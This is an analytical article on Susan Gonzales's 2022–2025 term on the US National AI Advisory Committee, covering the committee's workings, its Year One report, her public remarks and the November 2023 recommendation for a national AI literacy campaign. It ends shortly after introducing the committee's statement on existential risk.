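# Susan Gonzales on the US National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 to 2025

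## The committee and how Gonzales came to it

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US president on artificial intelligence. Susan Gonzales, the founder and chief executive of AIandYou, a nonprofit that teaches marginalized communities about AI, was one of its first members and served from April 2022 to April 2025. For part of her term she co-chaired the working group on education and awareness. The committee's November 2023 call for a national AI literacy campaign came from that group. The committee published nearly everything under its own name, so identifying Gonzales's own contributions requires knowing how it operated.

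### A committee that can only advise

Congress created the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. Under the act, the secretary of commerce appoints the members, and the committee advises the president and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal work on AI. The committee must report to the president and specified congressional committees at least once every three years.

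Congress gave the committee thirteen subjects, most of them about competitiveness, research and the running of the federal AI program. The one closest to Gonzales's work is AI and the workforce, which includes training for "historically underrepresented populations", such as minorities, low-income people and people with disabilities. The list does not include teaching the general public about AI. However, the activities of the wider National AI Initiative include informal education to prepare the public to "create, use, and interact with" AI systems, as NAIAC (2023) noted in an appendix to its Year One report. A public literacy campaign was therefore within the committee's remit, though arguably not close to its center.

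The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the committee. NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Charter* of September 2021 gives a yearly running cost of about $300,000, plus one and a half staff positions, and states that the committee is to "function solely as an advisory body". The renewed charter of 2024 keeps that advisory status and gives a cost of about $750,000, two staff positions and a limit of 35 members. The committee cannot issue rules or direct agencies to spend money, and nothing in section 5104 obliges anyone to carry out its recommendations.

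The committee must work openly under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the general law on outside panels that advise the government. A federal officer from NIST calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and attends. The government announces meetings in the Federal Register, and the public can inspect the committee's records. A fairly typical notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2023), set aside about ten minutes for public comments at the meeting of December 13, 2023, on a first-come, first-served basis, and made every emailed comment open to public inspection.

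After the committee's second meeting, in October 2022, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, wrote to raise "specific concerns about the NAIAC's failure to comply" with the act. CAIDP supported the committee's mission but wanted more transparency and public participation, starting with the posting of the committee's documents. NAIAC held only three public meetings in its first year but had reached its twenty-second by September 2024. There is more of a public record from 2023 on, both for the committee and for Gonzales.

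### The first members

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the first 27 members in a press release on April 14, 2022, which NIST reposted as *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee*. Each member had a three-year term, and the secretary could grant a second. Twelve members came from companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic, and seven came from universities. The other eight came from nonprofits and associations, including AIandYou, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the union federation), and BSA, the software industry's trade association. The department had received 487 nominations, and it reviewed the nominees it selected for security concerns and conflicts of interest.

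The department chose the members "in their individual capacity", as NAIAC put it, which has a legal meaning. Under the charter, someone the secretary appoints for individual expertise serves as a "special government employee", while someone appointed on behalf of a particular interest serves as a "representative". The first members were special government employees and served without pay. Gonzales therefore voted as an individual and not on behalf of AIandYou, and the same was true of the member from Google.

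Because of this status, members must also stay out of deliberations and votes on matters in which they, or an organization they serve as an officer, have a financial interest, unless an exception or a waiver applies. This rule covers heads of nonprofits as well as executives of AI companies, and AIandYou worked in the field on which Gonzales advised. Members must also add a disclaimer if they mention the committee while speaking publicly for themselves. The research institute Data & Society included one when it republished a statement by its director, Janet Haven, and three fellow members under the title *Member Perspective*. At an event on the committee's work in April 2023, where Gonzales was a panelist, the moderator from Brookings (2023) likewise told the audience that the speakers' views were their own. Such remarks are good evidence of an individual member's views but not of the committee's.

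### From draft to advice

A working group of a few members gathers information and writes a draft, which it cannot send to the White House itself. The full committee first discusses the draft at a public meeting and then votes on it. This requires a quorum of roughly half the members who have no conflict of interest in the matter. Reports required by law then go to the president and Congress through the secretary of commerce.

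NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Meeting Minutes* (2024), for February 22, 2024, illustrate how the committee considers a proposal. A subcommittee on law enforcement had proposed, among other things, narrowing an exception that lets federal agencies leave "sensitive" police uses of AI out of their public inventories. One member, Reggie Townsend of the software company SAS, asked whether this might hinder law enforcement agencies. Subcommittee members answered that the inventories hold very little detail. The committee and subcommittee agreed to replace the phrase "external review" with "oversight", since government staff would do the reviewing. Miriam Vogel, the chair, then called a roll-call vote. Sixteen members approved the proposal with edits, one recused herself, and seven were absent or did not respond.

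Nobody voted against any of the four texts before the committee that day. Members had apparently expressed any disagreement through edits by then, and the minutes seldom record who proposed an edit. A roll call of this kind is solid evidence that a member accepted a text, but it is weak evidence of how much she cared about it and doesn't show who wrote it.

The committee also published papers that are not advice. NIST's archive list, *NAIAC* (2025), separates 19 entries headed as recommendations from 14 "non-decisional documents". A typical non-decisional document is NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023), a guide to the arguments for regulation. The working group stated in it that the opinions "do not represent the views of the full Committee", so nothing in it can be taken as Gonzales's opinion. Some of these papers name their drafters. NAIAC's *Implementing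 the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), a proposal on how to apply NIST's framework for managing AI risks, names Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale, so it can be attributed only to those four. The list of recommendations includes a paper with almost the same title, also from October 2023, which can be attributed to the committee.

The committee may still have voted on a document that NIST labels non-decisional. NIST gives the Year One report that label, although many of its sentences begin "NAIAC recommends" and its introduction presents it as the consensus of the full committee. NIST also lists the law enforcement subcommittee's roadmap as non-decisional, yet the members voted on it one by one at the February 2024 meeting. It is therefore safer to attribute a position to an individual member only when her name appears in a roll call or under a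 signed statement, and to treat everything else as the committee's.

### Gonzales's career and her roles on the committee

Before joining the committee, Gonzales led community engagement for policy at Facebook (now Meta), the telecommunications company Comcast and other organizations, according to a short Brookings biography, *Susan Gonzales*. She had more than twenty years of experience in technology and tech policy, in Washington and Silicon Valley, according to the same biography. She launched AIandYou in 2019, according to a later biography, also titled *Susan Gonzales*, from the League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC), a civil rights organization.

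AIandYou aims to explain AI to marginalized communities "in easy-to-understand language" and to prepare them for its possible benefits and harms. For a time it also covered cryptocurrency, NFTs (digital tokens of ownership) and the metaverse. Neither biography includes the number of people the organization has taught or any measure of what they learned. This matters because the committee's literacy recommendation later relied on community nonprofits of much the same kind. LULAC also lists Gonzales as a board member of EqualAI, the nonprofit run by Vogel, the committee's chair.

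MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Vogel announced five working groups at the first meeting, on May 4, 2022, and that each member was to serve on two. Gonzales joined Supporting the U.S. Workforce and Providing Opportunity, which was led by Trooper Sanders, then head of the nonprofit Benefits Data Trust, and was to explore how to prepare and educate present and future workers for AI. The membership table in the Year One report also lists her in U.S. Leadership and Competitiveness, led by Yll Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project. That group looked at how the White House's AI office operated and how federal agencies might coordinate their work. Townsend sat on the same two groups, so he and Gonzales had spent a year on the same subjects before they led a group together.

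The groups changed after the first year. In June 2023 NIST published a list of nine new focus areas, including "Engagement, Education and Inclusion". By May 2024 there were five groups again, and NAIAC (2024) put AI Education & Awareness first among them. NAIAC's web page *National AI Advisory Committee*, as it stood in late 2024, lists Gonzales and Townsend as chairs of Education/Awareness. The other members are Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, and Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell. The page gives no starting date for the co-chairs. In a group of four, a co-chair presumably had a good deal of influence over the drafts.

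### What the committee meant by AI literacy

AI literacy, the focus of the group's work, had no settled definition. In its November 2023 recommendation, *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America*, NAIAC gave two working definitions from other writers and noted that more were coming. The first describes AI literacy as a set of competencies that let a person critically evaluate AI technologies, communicate and collaborate with AI, and use it as a tool at home, online and at work. The second describes it as the ability to use, monitor and critically evaluate what an AI system produces, without needing to be able to build one.

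For its own purposes, the committee defined AI literacy more modestly, as "a basic understanding of the benefits, risks and opportunities of AI" and of how AI affects daily life. It said it was particularly interested in the effects on underrepresented communities. It also treated awareness, the ability to recognize when AI is in use, as a precondition. For example, someone who does not know that software screened her job application can hardly weigh the risks of such screening.

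The committee defined AI literacy by what a person understands, while the other definitions rely on what she can do, which one can test by watching her. Under the committee's definition, a person who has never opened a chatbot might count as literate if she knows roughly what such systems are good for, where they go wrong and where she is likely to meet them. This definition suits an organization like AIandYou, which starts from plain explanation, but the text does not show who proposed it. The committee also distinguished AI literacy from the "digital literacy" that companies and agencies already paid for, which it described as basic internet use and training on the sponsor's own products.

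Still, NAIAC did not quite keep to its own definition. It went on to describe a campaign that must develop baseline awareness and also "specific competencies" that let people actively engage with AI tools. Including those competencies brings the campaign much closer to the definitions NAIAC had passed over, and teaching them would take considerably more time and money per person than only explaining AI.

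## The first year: the 2023 report and what Gonzales said about it

NAIAC finished its first report six months before it recommended a national literacy campaign, and the report did not propose one. The members discussed a draft in public on April 25, 2023. At that meeting Gina Raimondo, the secretary of commerce, told them that the government needed ways to prevent harm from AI within weeks and months, according to Nextgov's *President’s AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023). The final report is dated May 2023 but was not announced until June 22, according to Nextgov's *First AI advisory committee report stresses getting regulatory balance right* (2023).

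### Four themes and 24 actions

The advice in NAIAC's *Year 1 Report* (2023) falls under four themes, with 14 objectives and 24 recommended actions.

| Theme | Objectives | Actions | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership in trustworthy AI | 5 | 10 | Wider use of NIST's framework for managing AI risks; a chief responsible AI officer; at least $4.45 million more for civil rights enforcement at the Justice Department |
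| Leadership in research and development | 3 | 3 | Research on AI in its social setting; an observatory to measure progress in AI; shared national computing and data for researchers |
| Supporting the U.S. workforce and providing opportunity | 2 | 6 | Better labor market data; an AI-capable federal workforce |
| International cooperation | 4 | 5 | Translation and promotion of NIST's framework abroad; a multilateral AI research institute |

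In most of the 24 actions, the committee asked the White House, an agency or Congress to fill a post, fund an office or set up a new body. None of them is a campaign to teach the public about AI.

Miriam Vogel, the chair, gave part of the reason at a panel on April 26. She said that members had read their mandate strictly, as advice to the president and the White House, and had chosen items that "had to be said this year, in this budget cycle" (transcript, Brookings' *The Future of AI*, 2023). The committee recommended a campaign to the same president in November, so a strict reading of the mandate would not have ruled one out. Urgency and the budget calendar probably explain more.

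### The workforce theme

The first of the theme's two objectives is to modernize federal labor market data. NAIAC started from an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that machines could take over at least a third of the activities in about 60 percent of jobs by 2030. The federal labor information system relies on surveys of the national economy, so employers, job seekers and training providers often lack timely figures for their own region.

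The only action here is for the Labor Department to improve the system and request enough money to do so. NAIAC wanted real-time local data, closer attention to gig workers, and confidentiality rules like those of the Census Bureau, which may use its data only for statistics. It also wanted the department to publish the probable effects on jobs and the skills worth learning. Of everything in the theme, this would most directly help workers outside government.

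The other objective is an AI-capable federal workforce, and it has five actions:

- Develop an overall approach that covers new recruits, current staff and short-term experts.
- Train a new generation of civil servants. NAIAC proposed a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university with a first class of 500, whose graduates would owe the government five years of service. Existing colleges could offer similar degrees on the same terms.
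- Invest in current staff, through new career fields for AI, incentives for training, and introductory material on AI.
- Bring in more short-term talent by strengthening existing fellowships. One option was a civilian reserve whose members would work up to 38 days a year.
- Lower immigration barriers for technical specialists. More than half of the US AI workforce was born abroad, according to research from Georgetown University that NAIAC cited.

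NAIAC took several of these ideas from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an earlier federal panel. It added ethics, social science and public administration to the commission's more technical curriculum for the academy.

### Awareness and education in the report

AI literacy, Gonzales's subject, appears in the Year One report mostly in small or optional items. The report covers it most fully in the action on current federal staff, where NAIAC asked the administration to create content that explains what AI is, what it can and cannot do, where it goes wrong (bias and misinformation, for example) and how to look critically at its outputs. The model for this content was Elements of AI, a Finnish course. The content is very close to that of a literacy campaign, but the audience is federal employees.

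The report mentions the general public in its chapter on small and medium-sized organizations, where NAIAC proposed a new public-private body to help these organizations use AI responsibly. The committee listed four further things this body "could" produce, including teaching materials, some of them for the general public, with an emphasis on marginalized communities. In the chapter on international cooperation, the committee called large educational programs that promote awareness "essential" but recommended no action on them.

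The report mentions underrepresented communities far more often than public education. In the workforce chapter, they are mainly potential recruits. NAIAC wanted the academy to recruit especially from these communities, and it saw retraining as a way to diversify the government's senior ranks. Elsewhere, they are people the government should consult or protect from discrimination. The committee had not yet presented them as people who needed a basic explanation of AI, which is how AIandYou sees them.

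The closing section, on Years 2 and 3, is no more specific. The committee promised to study generative AI and its effects on work, and to ask how more people could benefit equitably. It mentioned education only as one of many fields that generative AI would affect. Yet members had already settled on education as a focus by then. Reggie Townsend, later Gonzales's co-chair, told the Brookings audience that the committee had announced a focus on awareness and education at its meeting the day before. Vogel listed education and inclusivity among the commitments for the second year.

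By June 22 this had become "Engagement, Education and Inclusion", one of the nine focus areas in NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Releases First Report*. The focus therefore dates from around the April meeting, although the final report does not mention it. It is unclear who first proposed it.

### Gonzales at Brookings

Gonzales sat on the April 26 panel with Vogel, Townsend and Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services. All four spoke as individuals. When the discussion turned to jobs, Gonzales left it to Townsend to describe what the committee had done, then gave her own perspective.

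Gonzales compared the debate about AI education to a ladder. She said schoolchildren on the lower third and graduate students on the top third get a lot of investment, but "the missing piece in the narrative are our workers". She had heard from a representative of a teachers' union in Baltimore who kept getting offers from companies for AI tools they said would change her life. The teacher replied that she did not know what AI was and asked how she could embrace the tool.

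Gonzales gave no figures for who gets the investment, and Sivasubramanian soon argued for more of it at the top, in university education and research. But the Year One report fits her complaint fairly well, because the academy and the immigration proposal both serve people headed for AI careers, and the training for people who already have jobs is for federal staff.

She argued more broadly that most people do not know there is anything they need to learn. Many believed that AI had arrived with ChatGPT, but they had been using it for years, every time they picked up a phone. If you apply for a loan on your phone, for example, she said an AI tool will track how many mistakes you make. You will probably make more than on another device, and "you might get declined for a loan because of that".

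This example is accurate only if lenders' software counts errors, people make more errors on phones, and the count can lead to a refusal. Gonzales named no lender, product or study to support any of these claims. Government Technology's *National AI Committee*, a news report on the panel, repeated the example as fact, also without a source. The example is best treated as an unverified illustration.

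The Year One report contains related evidence about a different practice, the screening of rental applicants. It cites a statement the Justice Department filed in a case alleging that screening software discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants for rental housing. NAIAC also noted that individuals and civil rights agencies often cannot see what data a company's tool uses. If a lender did count typing errors, an applicant would have trouble finding out. Even an applicant who knew would gain little if she could apply only on a phone.

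When a congressional aide asked how to reach people who are already in jobs, Gonzales talked about employers. She described an article about customer service workers in the telecom industry, where a chatbot graded every word they spoke. The companies became more efficient, but some workers found the grading so stressful that they quit. Companies like to say that AI "augments" jobs and does not replace them, she said, so they should explain what they are doing to help workers adapt. She attributed the stress to unfamiliarity with this type of work. That is one possible cause, but workers may also quit because they dislike having a machine grade every word, and training would not change that.

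Her sharpest remarks were about the companies that develop AI. She said some chief executives had declared their commitment to responsible AI a week after they "decimated their ethical AI departments". She had read one large company's statement on trustworthy AI and found it full of phrases like "aspire to" and "strive to". She named no company, so her account of the timing is hard to check. Vogel immediately reminded the audience that these were individual comments.

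Government Technology reported that Gonzales and Townsend called for public education and awareness campaigns. In the transcript, they described education and awareness as work for the coming year, but neither explicitly asked for a campaign. Townsend came closest to stating a goal for one when he said he wanted people to have a baseline understanding of AI, like the one they have of electricity. Few people have studied electricity, he said, but everyone knows not to put a fork in a socket.

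### The podcast interview

In July 2023 Gonzales gave an interview to the journalist Alicia Menendez, published as Latina to Latina's *Why Susan Gonzales Wants You to Understand Artificial Intelligence*. She emphasized AI's opportunities more than its risks. She said that a woman who runs a small business from her phone could very likely find an AI tool to improve her marketing, but that people in marginalized communities will not adopt such tools unless they have a basic understanding of them. She had become interested in AI at Facebook, where she saw it make the platform accessible to blind users and wondered what it might do for other groups.

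The claim that people must understand a technology before they adopt it is doubtful as a general rule. ChatGPT had just spread at record speed among people who mostly did not know how it worked, and Gonzales herself often pointed out that people use AI without realizing it. Her argument is stronger for tools that people have to seek out and perhaps pay for, such as marketing software. She offered no evidence on how much a lack of understanding holds small businesses back.

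She also gave listeners advice about privacy. On every new website, she opens the cookie settings and turns off everything that is not strictly required, because this gives her control over what others can learn about her. This is a modest example of how literacy can help one person, and it requires each person to change the settings at each site.

### The signed perspectives

Ten members signed seven individual statements at the back of the Year One report. Gonzales wrote one of them alone, a two-paragraph statement on "Inclusivity in AI". She argued that AI systems work better when the people who build them draw on diverse perspectives, knowledge and data. She also promised that the committee would seek input from many communities, "especially the underrepresented".

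Gonzales's written statement of May 2023 makes an argument about who should take part in building AI and advising on it. It does not call for AI literacy or public education; she made that case on the panel and the podcast. She presented inclusivity as a key theme that the members had identified as a group, but it is not one of the report's four themes, and none of the 14 objectives has that name.

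The statement by Janet Haven, Liz O'Sullivan, Amanda Ballantyne and Frank Pasquale is much more critical. Haven's institute, Data & Society, published the version in the public draft. The four welcomed many of the recommendations but called the report's treatment of rights "insufficient". They had wanted the committee to build its work on a framework like the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House issued in October 2022. They asked Congress for legislation, starting with data privacy, and for audits and impact assessments to hold AI companies accountable. In the final version, they changed "evidence of societal impact" to evidence of "societal impacts and harms".

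Gonzales and the four were all concerned about marginalized groups and workers, and all wanted the committee to hear from more people. They differed mainly over remedies. Gonzales advised people to refuse cookies, while the four wanted a privacy law that would protect people who never open the settings. For workers under automated monitoring, she asked employers to explain how they help people adapt, while the four asked for new protections.

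These positions are compatible, since people who understand a harm are more likely to demand a law against it. But a person can learn a lot about automated decisions and still have no way to contest one. Gonzales did not sign the joint statement, but this is weak evidence of disagreement because nothing shows whether the four invited her to sign.

### The complaint about openness

CAIDP, the advocacy group, sent its complaint about the committee's secrecy on October 28, 2022, and asked for a formal reply by November 11. It objected that the committee had not posted its meeting records or public comments and still lacked the law enforcement subcommittee that Congress had required. It also asked for a reason for using a contractor. NIST had announced in July that it would hire the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization, for tasks that included drafting the committee's reports.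 NAIAC credited the content of the Year One report to its working groups, so it is unclear how much of the wording came from the contractor, which is one more reason not to attribute particular sentences to Gonzales or any other member.

In November 2022 CAIDP launched a *Transparency Project* (2022) to obtain government records on AI policy under federal transparency laws and publish them. In a March 2023 letter, CAIDP (2023) told the committee that its earlier concerns "remain" and asked for a chance to comment on the draft report. It cited a related body, the task force on a national AI research resource, which had taken public comments on its interim report for about five weeks and received 24 responses.

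CAIDP's page on the committee mentions no formal reply, but the committee and NIST acted on several of the points. They posted the October comments after the first letter, and NIST created a page for public comments on March 15, 2023, twelve days after the second letter. The subcommittee got its members in April. The committee also put its draft report online and discussed it at a meeting open to the public in person and online.

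The committee responded less fully to the request for comment on the draft. One day after the public discussion, Vogel told the Brookings audience that only copy edits remained, so people could read the draft but had little chance of changing it. Haven and her three colleagues made a similar criticism from inside the committee when they called for "much more public engagement and public deliberation" over the next two years.

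The committee was more open in its second year. It held expert briefings in June and invited written comments before its July 19 meeting on the working groups' priorities, according to NIST's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee July Updates* (2023). The public could therefore comment on the new education focus before the group had produced a recommendation.

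## The November 2023 recommendation for a national AI literacy campaign

Before the committee recommended the campaign, leaders of the marginalized communities it most wanted to reach briefed it on their priorities in three virtual sessions, on June 20, 22 and 27, 2023. NAIAC's *Findings* (2023), a non-decisional document from the same month as the recommendation, lists 19 speakers. Most represented advocacy groups, such as the NAACP, the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and the American Association of People with Disabilities. Others came from the AI practitioner associations Black in AI, LatinX in AI, Indigenous in AI, Queer in AI and Women in AI. NAIAC also mentioned worker unions among the attendees, but none of the 19 speakers represented one.

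### What the speakers asked for

An appendix to NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023) on AI literacy summarizes the feedback. The committee acted on some requests and left others alone.

| Request | What NAIAC proposed |
|---|---|
| Teaching in several languages, adapted to each culture | Local programs that fit each community's needs; nothing on languages |
| Education through trusted community groups | Grants and company money for local nonprofits |
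| Guidance on how to tell whether an AI system made a decision about you | No specific action |
| Control over personal and community data | Literacy as a way to gain control; no new rights |
| Standard documents on how companies reduce bias | No action |

Several speakers wanted things that teaching cannot provide. According to NAIAC, Emily Chi of Asian Americans Advancing Justice wanted the government to consult communities about the use of their data and let people opt out of any system. Yang Cheung of Women in AI wanted stronger federal enforcement of privacy protections. Mason Grimshaw of Indigenous in AI said that a community must decide when others may use its data. In his case, that data is often recordings of "grandmas telling stories".

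NAIAC published most of these demands only as findings, while it turned the requests for education into recommendations. Although it made other recommendations on rights that autumn, a president who read only the literacy recommendation would have thought that the speakers mainly wanted education.

### The four recommendations

NAIAC's first recommendation was that the government create a national AI literacy campaign, with priority for college students, the workforce, underrepresented communities and adults in the jobs AI is most likely to displace. Gonzales had complained in April that the debate left out workers, and the list includes them. But it also includes almost everyone else of working age, so it hardly sets priorities.

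In its second recommendation, NAIAC called for a partnership of companies, federal agencies and nonprofits, modeled on the Biden administration's digital equity campaign. Companies would volunteer to pay for literacy programs that are not about their own products, or give resources to nonprofits that run local programs. Agencies such as the Commerce Department, the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs would reclassify existing grants so nonprofits could spend them on AI literacy. A central website and app would list what was already available.

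Reclassifying a grant does not add money. Unless Congress raised the agencies' budgets, funding for AI literacy would come out of other spending, and NAIAC did not say what would be cut.

Third, NAIAC wanted investment in formal education through state authorities, school districts and colleges. It also wanted professional associations of doctors, social workers and lawyers to help build AI literacy into licensing and continuing education, and unions such as the AFL-CIO to demand training in contract negotiations. This is a sensible way to reach adults who will never sign up for a course. But state authorities license these professions, and the AFL-CIO is a federation whose member unions do most of the bargaining, so the associations and the AFL-CIO could do little more than persuade others.

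The last recommendation was for informal learning, such as public sessions and social media campaigns. NAIAC proposed working with libraries, museums and broadcasters, and with groups that represent underserved communities, disabled people and veterans. It also wanted offline activities, because about 20 percent of households had no internet access at home.

The document has no budget, timetable or lead agency, and no measure of what people should know by the end of the campaign. The committee was more demanding elsewhere that month, when NAIAC's *Recommendations* (2023) on lifelong AI careers called for "measurable commitments from employers" to hire and mentor older workers.

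### The AI Literacy Fund

To pay for the campaign, NAIAC proposed an AI Literacy Fund modeled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, low-income households, schools, libraries and rural health care providers. Telecommunications companies have to pay a share of their interstate and international revenue into the Universal Service Fund. The Federal Communications Commission sets that share every quarter, and in late 2023 it was about a third. The companies usually pass the charge on to customers. The Supreme Court upheld the fund's contribution system in June 2025.

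The AI fund would instead rely on what organizations that develop or deploy AI "voluntarily committed", without the compulsory payments that make the model work. If the public comes to understand AI better, every AI company benefits whether or not it paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Companies that do give have an incentive to fund training on their own products, which is what NAIAC disliked about existing digital literacy programs.

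As an alternative, NAIAC suggested asking Congress to consider "revenue-raising measures" for AI literacy. This is much closer to the real Universal Service Fund but would be harder to design, because phone revenue is fairly easy to identify, while "deploying AI" could describe any shop with a chatbot on its website.

Some committee members had an interest in how the campaign was funded. A voluntary fund would cost corporate members' companies less than a levy, and the money would go to nonprofits like Gonzales's AIandYou. The recommendation names no recipients, and nothing suggests that Gonzales or anyone else broke the conflict-of-interest rules.

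### The evidence that people needed it

NAIAC's evidence that the campaign was needed came largely from the Pew Research Center. According to NAIAC, only 30 percent of respondents could correctly identify common uses of AI. For the original survey, *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (2023), Pew gave about 11,000 adults six multiple-choice questions in December 2022 on everyday uses of AI, such as customer service chatbots and product recommendations. The 30 percent are those who answered all six correctly. Another 38 percent got three to five right, so about two-thirds of adults recognized AI in at least half of the examples.

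The figures by race use the same scale, with "high awareness" for a perfect score and "low awareness" for two correct answers or fewer.

| Group | High awareness | Low awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Asian Americans | 40% | 21% |
| White Americans | 34% | 28% |
| Hispanic Americans | 23% | 39% |
| Black Americans | 15% | 47% |

These large gaps support NAIAC's wish to reach Black and Hispanic communities early. They do not show that race itself explains the difference, because awareness in the survey also rose steeply with education and income. NAIAC also concluded that these communities would become "increasingly less able" to make informed choices, a trend that one survey cannot show.

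Some of the other evidence is weaker. The comparison of managers' and employees' views of AI comes from Krista, a company that sells AI software, and one figure on the shortage of AI talent comes from an infographic by another software company, SnapLogic. NAIAC also cited an estimate that language models will affect some of the tasks done by 80 percent of US workers. The estimate measures how much work the models could speed up and doesn't predict job losses.

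Newer figures support the case for awareness better than Pew's 2022 quiz, because they show a gap that bothers people themselves, while the quiz tested what Pew thought people ought to recognize. In Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 76 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI system had made a picture, video or text, but 53 percent had little or no confidence that they could.

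### Whether understanding makes people more favorable

NAIAC also suggested that literacy might relieve some "AI anxiety". It noted that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI had risen from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and suggested that lack of literacy might be one cause. It added that, according to research, people who understand AI better tend to view it more favorably, but gave no footnote for this claim.

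Pew's August 2023 figures, which NAIAC cited for the rise in concern, give mixed evidence on whether lack of awareness causes concern about AI. Among people who had heard a lot about AI, 47 percent were more concerned than excited, compared with 58 percent of those who had heard only a little. But since December 2022, concern had grown by 16 percentage points among those who had heard a lot and by 19 among those who had heard a little, while more people were hearing about AI. If lack of awareness were the main cause, concern should have fallen. Overall concern has changed little since then, and stood at 50 percent in Pew's 2025 survey, although the share of adults who had used ChatGPT had roughly doubled in two years.

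NAIAC's claim has some support in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Queensland and KPMG, which the committee cited on other points. People who said they understood AI better were more likely to trust and accept it, but their ratings of their own understanding may partly reflect enthusiasm or confidence.

Tully, Longoni and Appel found nearly the opposite in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (*Journal of Marketing*, 2025). Data from many countries and six further studies showed that people who know less about AI are typically more willing to use it. Beliefs about AI's capability or ethics did not explain the difference. People with lower literacy were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The pattern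 weakened for tasks that do not seem to need such qualities. The researchers warned that efforts to demystify AI might make it less appealing.

These results can be reconciled, because approving of AI in general is different from wanting to use it for a particular task. Someone who learns how a chatbot works may worry less about AI taking over and also stop asking it for medical advice. The results are mostly correlations, so they cannot show how a course would affect the people who take it. But they do cast doubt on NAIAC's unqualified statement, and Tully and her colleagues' results count against Gonzales's view that people need a basic understanding before they will adopt AI tools.

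The campaign's purpose is more important. NAIAC questioned whether the public was prepared to "understand, embrace, trust or adapt to" a world full of AI, which groups understanding AI with accepting it. A student who correctly refuses a bad tool shows that a course in judging AI has worked, but the same refusal counts as a failure if the aim is acceptance. This difference matters even more if AI companies provide the funding.

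NAIAC did cite one good test of teaching people to judge what they read, though it concerned false news, not AI. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news* (Guess et al., 2020) tested short tips on how to spot false stories. Americans who read the tips became about 27 percent better at telling mainstream headlines from false ones, and some of the effect lasted for weeks. They also became slightly more suspicious of true headlines. The tips had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Short lessons can therefore work, but those that help the general public may not help the communities NAIAC put first.

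### Harms that people cannot avoid

The campaign's courses would not protect people from many of the harms in NAIAC's findings, because those harms do not depend on what the victim knows. Landlords use screening software that can count medical debt against a disabled applicant who is able to pay the rent. Programs that calculate hours of home care have arbitrarily cut people's benefits, putting them at risk of having to move to a nursing facility. Police have arrested people after false face recognition matches.

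Literacy can still help afterward. Someone who suspects that software rejected her can ask questions, find a lawyer or complain to an agency, but she first has to know that software was involved. The disability and LGBTQ+ groups had asked for guidance on this. A duty to tell people about automated decisions, with a right to appeal, would help them more than general awareness, and literacy would then help them use these protections.

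The passage on data has the same difficulty, because knowledge gives people power over their data only where the company or the law provides a choice. NAIAC wrote that literacy would give people "meaningful power over their data", but it also noted complaints that users had no alternative to the terms companies offered. One *Washington Post* article it cited has a headline about Instagram posts that train AI, ending "There's little you can do about it."

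NAIAC treated workers' anxiety in a similar way. It quoted the psychologist Leslie Hammer, who said that information about AI and employee input into the changes would together reduce distress, but the committee mentioned only literacy in its own conclusion.

### The disclaimer and the missing vote

After four numbered recommendations and several pages of argument, NAIAC printed a disclaimer that the text is a "non-decisional document" that "does not offer formal recommendations" and does not represent the views of the full committee. This contradicts the title. If the disclaimer is correct, only a few members proposed the campaign.

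NAIAC's later conduct suggests that it treated the text as a recommendation. Both NAIAC and NIST list it under recommendations, separately from the non-decisional documents. In a May 2024 summary of its impact, NAIAC counted AI literacy among the topics of its 18 recommendation reports and memos. The *Year-Two Insights Report* (NAIAC, 2024) includes AI literacy among the subjects of the committee's second-year work, and NAIAC (2025) put awareness and literacy second among ten priorities in its draft advice to the new administration.

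The disclaimer is probably left over from a draft. The working group on rights used nearly the same wording in NAIAC's non-decisional proposal of October 2023, which suggests it was a standard notice for drafts. The appendix to the literacy text still refers to "this working group". The recommendation on older workers, from the same month and in the same format, has no disclaimer.

NAIAC's members probably approved the recommendation for the campaign on November 15, 2023, but no roll call is public, so it is unknown how Gonzales voted or whether she voted at all. NIST had announced in a Federal Register notice, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, that the committee would deliberate on draft findings and recommendations at an open meeting that day. NAIAC's web page lists the meeting but has no minutes, and NIST asks anyone who wants unlisted minutes to request them by email.

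Her part in the writing is just as hard to establish. NAIAC's February 2024 minutes credit the campaign to the Education/Awareness working group, which Gonzales co-chaired, though possibly not yet in November 2023. The recommendation names no member as its author. It thanks Sterlina Smith and Kristi Boyd for research and support. Several web links in the published file still contain an email address for Smith at SAS, Townsend's company, so Townsend's staff apparently helped with the document. The emphasis on workers matches Gonzales's remarks at Brookings, but Townsend sat on the same panel and also wanted public education.

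## Other votes, advice to the Trump administration, and what followed

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. NAIAC joined the public debate that October, a month before it recommended the literacy campaign, with the two-sentence *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). The committee said that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or crowd out AI's opportunities.

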